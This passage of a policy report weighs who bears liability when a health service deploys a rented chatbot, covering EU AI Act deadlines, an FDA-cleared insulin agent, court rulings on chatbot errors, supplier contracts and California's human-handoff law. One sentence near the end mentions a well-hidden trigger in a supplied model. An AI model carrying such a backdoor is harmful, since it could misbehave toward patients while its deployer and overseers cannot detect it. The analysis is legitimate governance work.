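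Many of these duties don't apply yet. The dates in the table come from the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its researchers updated in October 2026, and from *Article 111*, which gives the dates for existing products.

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Article 53, for models new to the market since 2 August 2025 | Already in force, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 53, for older models | 2 August 2027 |
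| High-risk uses on the Act's own list | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

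The transition periods favour the suppliers of old components. If the general assistant runs on a model from 2024, its supplier has until August 2027 to provide the documentation. According to the European Commission, whether the Act applies to a system that was on the market before its rules took effect depends on the category of system and on whether somebody significantly modifies it. Connecting an old chatbot to a new system might count as such a modification, so the health service should get legal advice before connecting them.

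### UpDoc, a medical device that talks to patients

Makers of medical devices often have to satisfy a regulator or an outside auditor before selling them. In June 2026, the American company UpDoc announced clearance of what it described as the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models, according to *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, a briefing by the law firm McGuireWoods.

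The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the product six months earlier as an insulin dose calculator for adults with type 2 diabetes. The FDA's clearance letter and attached summary (2025) don't mention a language model or name a supplier of one, and neither does its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. The FDA judged the product equivalent to an older dose calculator called d-Nav. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* notes that the conversational agent didn't trigger a De Novo review, the FDA's route for new kinds of device.

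The conversational part of UpDoc plays a limited role. A clinician enters the patient's starting and maximum doses, the target glucose range and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken to the UpDoc Agent by text or voice. UpDoc's software calculates the next dose from the clinician's plan, and the agent passes on the instructions.

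Several limits reduce the harm that a mistake could do:

- By default, the dose can't change by more than 20% at a time, though the clinician can set a different limit.
- If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.
- Repeated decreases in the dose trigger a review by the clinician.

The agent could still record a wrong number. Suppose a patient on 30 units has a reading of 90 and the agent logs it as 190. The default limit would keep the next dose to 36 units at most. But if similar errors led to the largest allowed increase at the next two adjustments as well, the dose could reach about 52 units, unless the clinician had set a lower maximum.

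UpDoc tested its software, its cybersecurity and whether people could use it safely, but did no clinical testing. The FDA's documents don't show how often the agent records something incorrectly.

The FDA also approved a plan that lets UpDoc make certain changes without a new application. These cover default settings, insulin products, dosing options, the user interface and ways of entering data. Each change must pass every test, and the dose calculation must remain deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose. UpDoc must assess whether any other change needs a new application.

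The list doesn't include replacing the conversational model. If an outside supplier hosted that model and changed it without UpDoc's knowledge, UpDoc couldn't make the assessment. The plan does allow UpDoc to add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin as interface changes. Adding a language to a fixed menu mostly requires translation, but a language model needs separate tests in each language.

The clearance is good evidence that a regulator will accept a conversational component with a narrow task and firm limits. The documents don't establish whether UpDoc rents its model, so the clearance isn't evidence that the FDA will accept a rented one.

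### What European auditors think of rented models

In Europe, organisations called notified bodies audit many medical devices before their makers can sell them. Oliver Eidel, a doctor and consultant, reports in OpenRegulatory's *Can You Use the OpenAI API In Your Medical Device?* (2025) that he asked a senior person at one of them whether a device could use a model hosted by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The informal answer was that it realistically couldn't. The supplier might change the weights, shorten answers when its servers were busy, or end the business relationship.

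Other auditors then contacted Eidel, who summarised their views in March 2026. Some thought an outside model was like any other software library, which can also go offline or lose its maintainer. They would allow an outside model, but suggested heavy logging and monitoring. Others would not allow one, because they thought a manufacturer must have full control over how its product is developed.

Eidel considers the second view irrational. Models that a company can host itself tend to perform worse than the best rented ones, and a small manufacturer is unlikely to keep its servers running as reliably as a large supplier. These arguments are strong when a device needs a very capable model, but weaker when the model only has to pick one of 300 approved pages.

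Eidel also thinks a supplier is very unlikely to alter a pinned version. But the faults that degraded Anthropic's models for weeks in 2025 show that replies can get worse without anyone deciding to change the model. The auditors who want monitoring address this risk better. The auditors' views are all anonymous and informal, so a manufacturer can't rely on them, and the result of its audit may depend on which auditor it gets.

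### What courts have decided

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. As PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts, the chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada had no such policy and refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this argument "a remarkable submission", and in February 2024 the tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

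The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. But its reasoning doesn't depend on how a chatbot works, so it would apply equally to a script from 2010 and a rented language model. A company that can't read its chatbot's code would have no better defence than Air Canada had. The case did not settle what the chatbot's supplier might owe the airline.

In May 2025, a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a case brought after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and the journalist had not believed the claim. A health service could not count on the same defence, because it offers its chatbot to patients so that they will rely on the answers.

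In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the maker of a companion chatbot over her son's death. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was responsible.

An EU directive may make claims against suppliers easier. It treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the whole product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

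### What a deployer can recover from its supplier

If the health service pays compensation to a patient, it may try to recover the money from its supplier. Standard contracts for hosted software usually make that difficult. The supplier typically makes no promise that the output is accurate, excludes liability for indirect losses, and caps its total liability, often at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

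Suppose the service pays the assistant's supplier $60,000 a year and settles a patient's claim for $1.5 million. Under a limit of that kind, the service could recover at most 4% of the settlement. It would also have to show that the supplier broke the contract, and a wrong answer isn't a breach if the supplier never promised correct answers. McGuireWoods advises health-care providers to review both their contracts with suppliers and their malpractice insurance.

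A small customer has little chance of negotiating a much higher limit, but it may be able to get better information. Kostakis Bouzoukas, writing in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Governing Supply Chains for AI Systems*, argues that ordinary supplier reviews assume the buyer controls when updates happen and can reproduce failures itself. Neither may be true of a hosted model. Bouzoukas lists controls that a company should have before it launches a product that depends on one. For the health service, the most useful would be:

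| Contract term | What the health service could do with it |
|---|---|
| Notice before each change | Test the new version before patients use it |
| A way to return to the previous version | Keep the version that passed if the new one fails |
| Access to the supplier's logs | Find out whether a model, a filter or a server fault caused a bad reply |
| A statement of which messages the supplier keeps, and for how long | Hold the supplier to a specific promise |
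| Named contacts and response times | Get help during an incident |
| A plan for ending the contract | Have a fallback ready before the supplier withdraws |

A clear term about changes might also have prevented the dispute over whether Tessa's upgrade was part of its supplier's contract.

Bouzoukas would treat a product as not ready to launch unless the company can show, within one business day of a major change or incident, what changed, whom it affected and which controls worked. The health service could show the last two from its wrapper's log, but only the supplier can explain what changed. This standard is sensible for advice about medicines but too strict for questions about parking.

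### Where the burden should fall

The health service, as deployer, decides whether to use a chatbot and which questions the chatbot may answer. It can put a wrapper around the chatbot or have a nurse check its answers, and it deals directly with patients, who may not know that a supplier exists. If the health service could avoid liability by renting a chatbot, it would have little reason to choose a well-documented one over a cheap one. A supplier that sells the same model to banks, games companies and hospitals can't plan for every use. If it had to pay for all its customers' mistakes, it would probably forbid medical use or charge everyone more.

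On the other hand, making somebody pay for harm prevents more of it only if they can do something about the cause. The health service can't search the training data for withdrawn leaflets or retrain the model, but the supplier can, and one correction would protect all the supplier's customers. Leaving the work to deployers is also wasteful. If a thousand of them each used ten weeks of a nurse's time to test the same model, that would total about 190 years, much of it spent finding the same faults. Some of that testing would still be necessary, because each deployer's users ask different questions.

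These arguments can both be right, because compensating a patient and providing evidence are separate duties. A patient should be able to claim from the health service without first working out which of three bots, a wrapper or two outside companies caused the bad reply. The supplier should have to provide the evidence only it holds and reimburse the service for harm caused by anything the supplier concealed or changed without notice.

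A health service should bear the cost if its wrapper software books an appointment for the wrong date, and the supplier should bear it if it removes a safety filter without warning. Responsibility is harder to assign when the chatbot invents a dose. If the supplier had warned that its model sometimes invents medical facts, the service knew the risk when it let the chatbot write to patients. Disclosure can therefore shift responsibility to the deployer. This gives suppliers a good reason to admit weaknesses, but also a reason to list so many that nobody can tell which ones matter.

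Neither side may be able to find a well-hidden trigger, so it makes sense for the health service to carry insurance for that risk.

### California's right to reach a person

A new California law will require one kind of fallback, whichever chatbot a company uses. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers private businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

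According to GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), a business must let customers ask for a human agent through any channel it uses for customer service, at least during its regular hours. It must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or to offer a specific appointment within one business day. Once connected, customers should not have to wait more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total. The business also must not present a chatbot as a human.

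The law defines a customer service chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", which may exclude old scripted bots. But the right to reach a person doesn't depend on that definition, so a company can't avoid it by keeping an old scripted bot.

Enforcement is fairly mild. A first violation can cost up to $5,000 and each later one up to $10,000. Only public prosecutors can bring a case, and a business can meet the good-faith standard by using commercially reasonable methods. Still, PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys, which sell customer-service software, are building the handover to a human into their products. That should make it easier for smaller companies to offer a human fallback.

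The fallback still needs enough staff. If 2% of the health service's 100,000 monthly conversations ended in a request for a person, and each call took ten minutes, the calls would take 333 hours a month, or the work of about two full-time employees. The service would need more staff at busy times to keep waits under 15 minutes.

However, the law wouldn't protect most patients, because it exempts hospitals' communications about care, including appointment scheduling, and doesn't cover public bodies. An appointment within one business day may be soon enough for a billing dispute, but it is far too late for a patient with chest pain.
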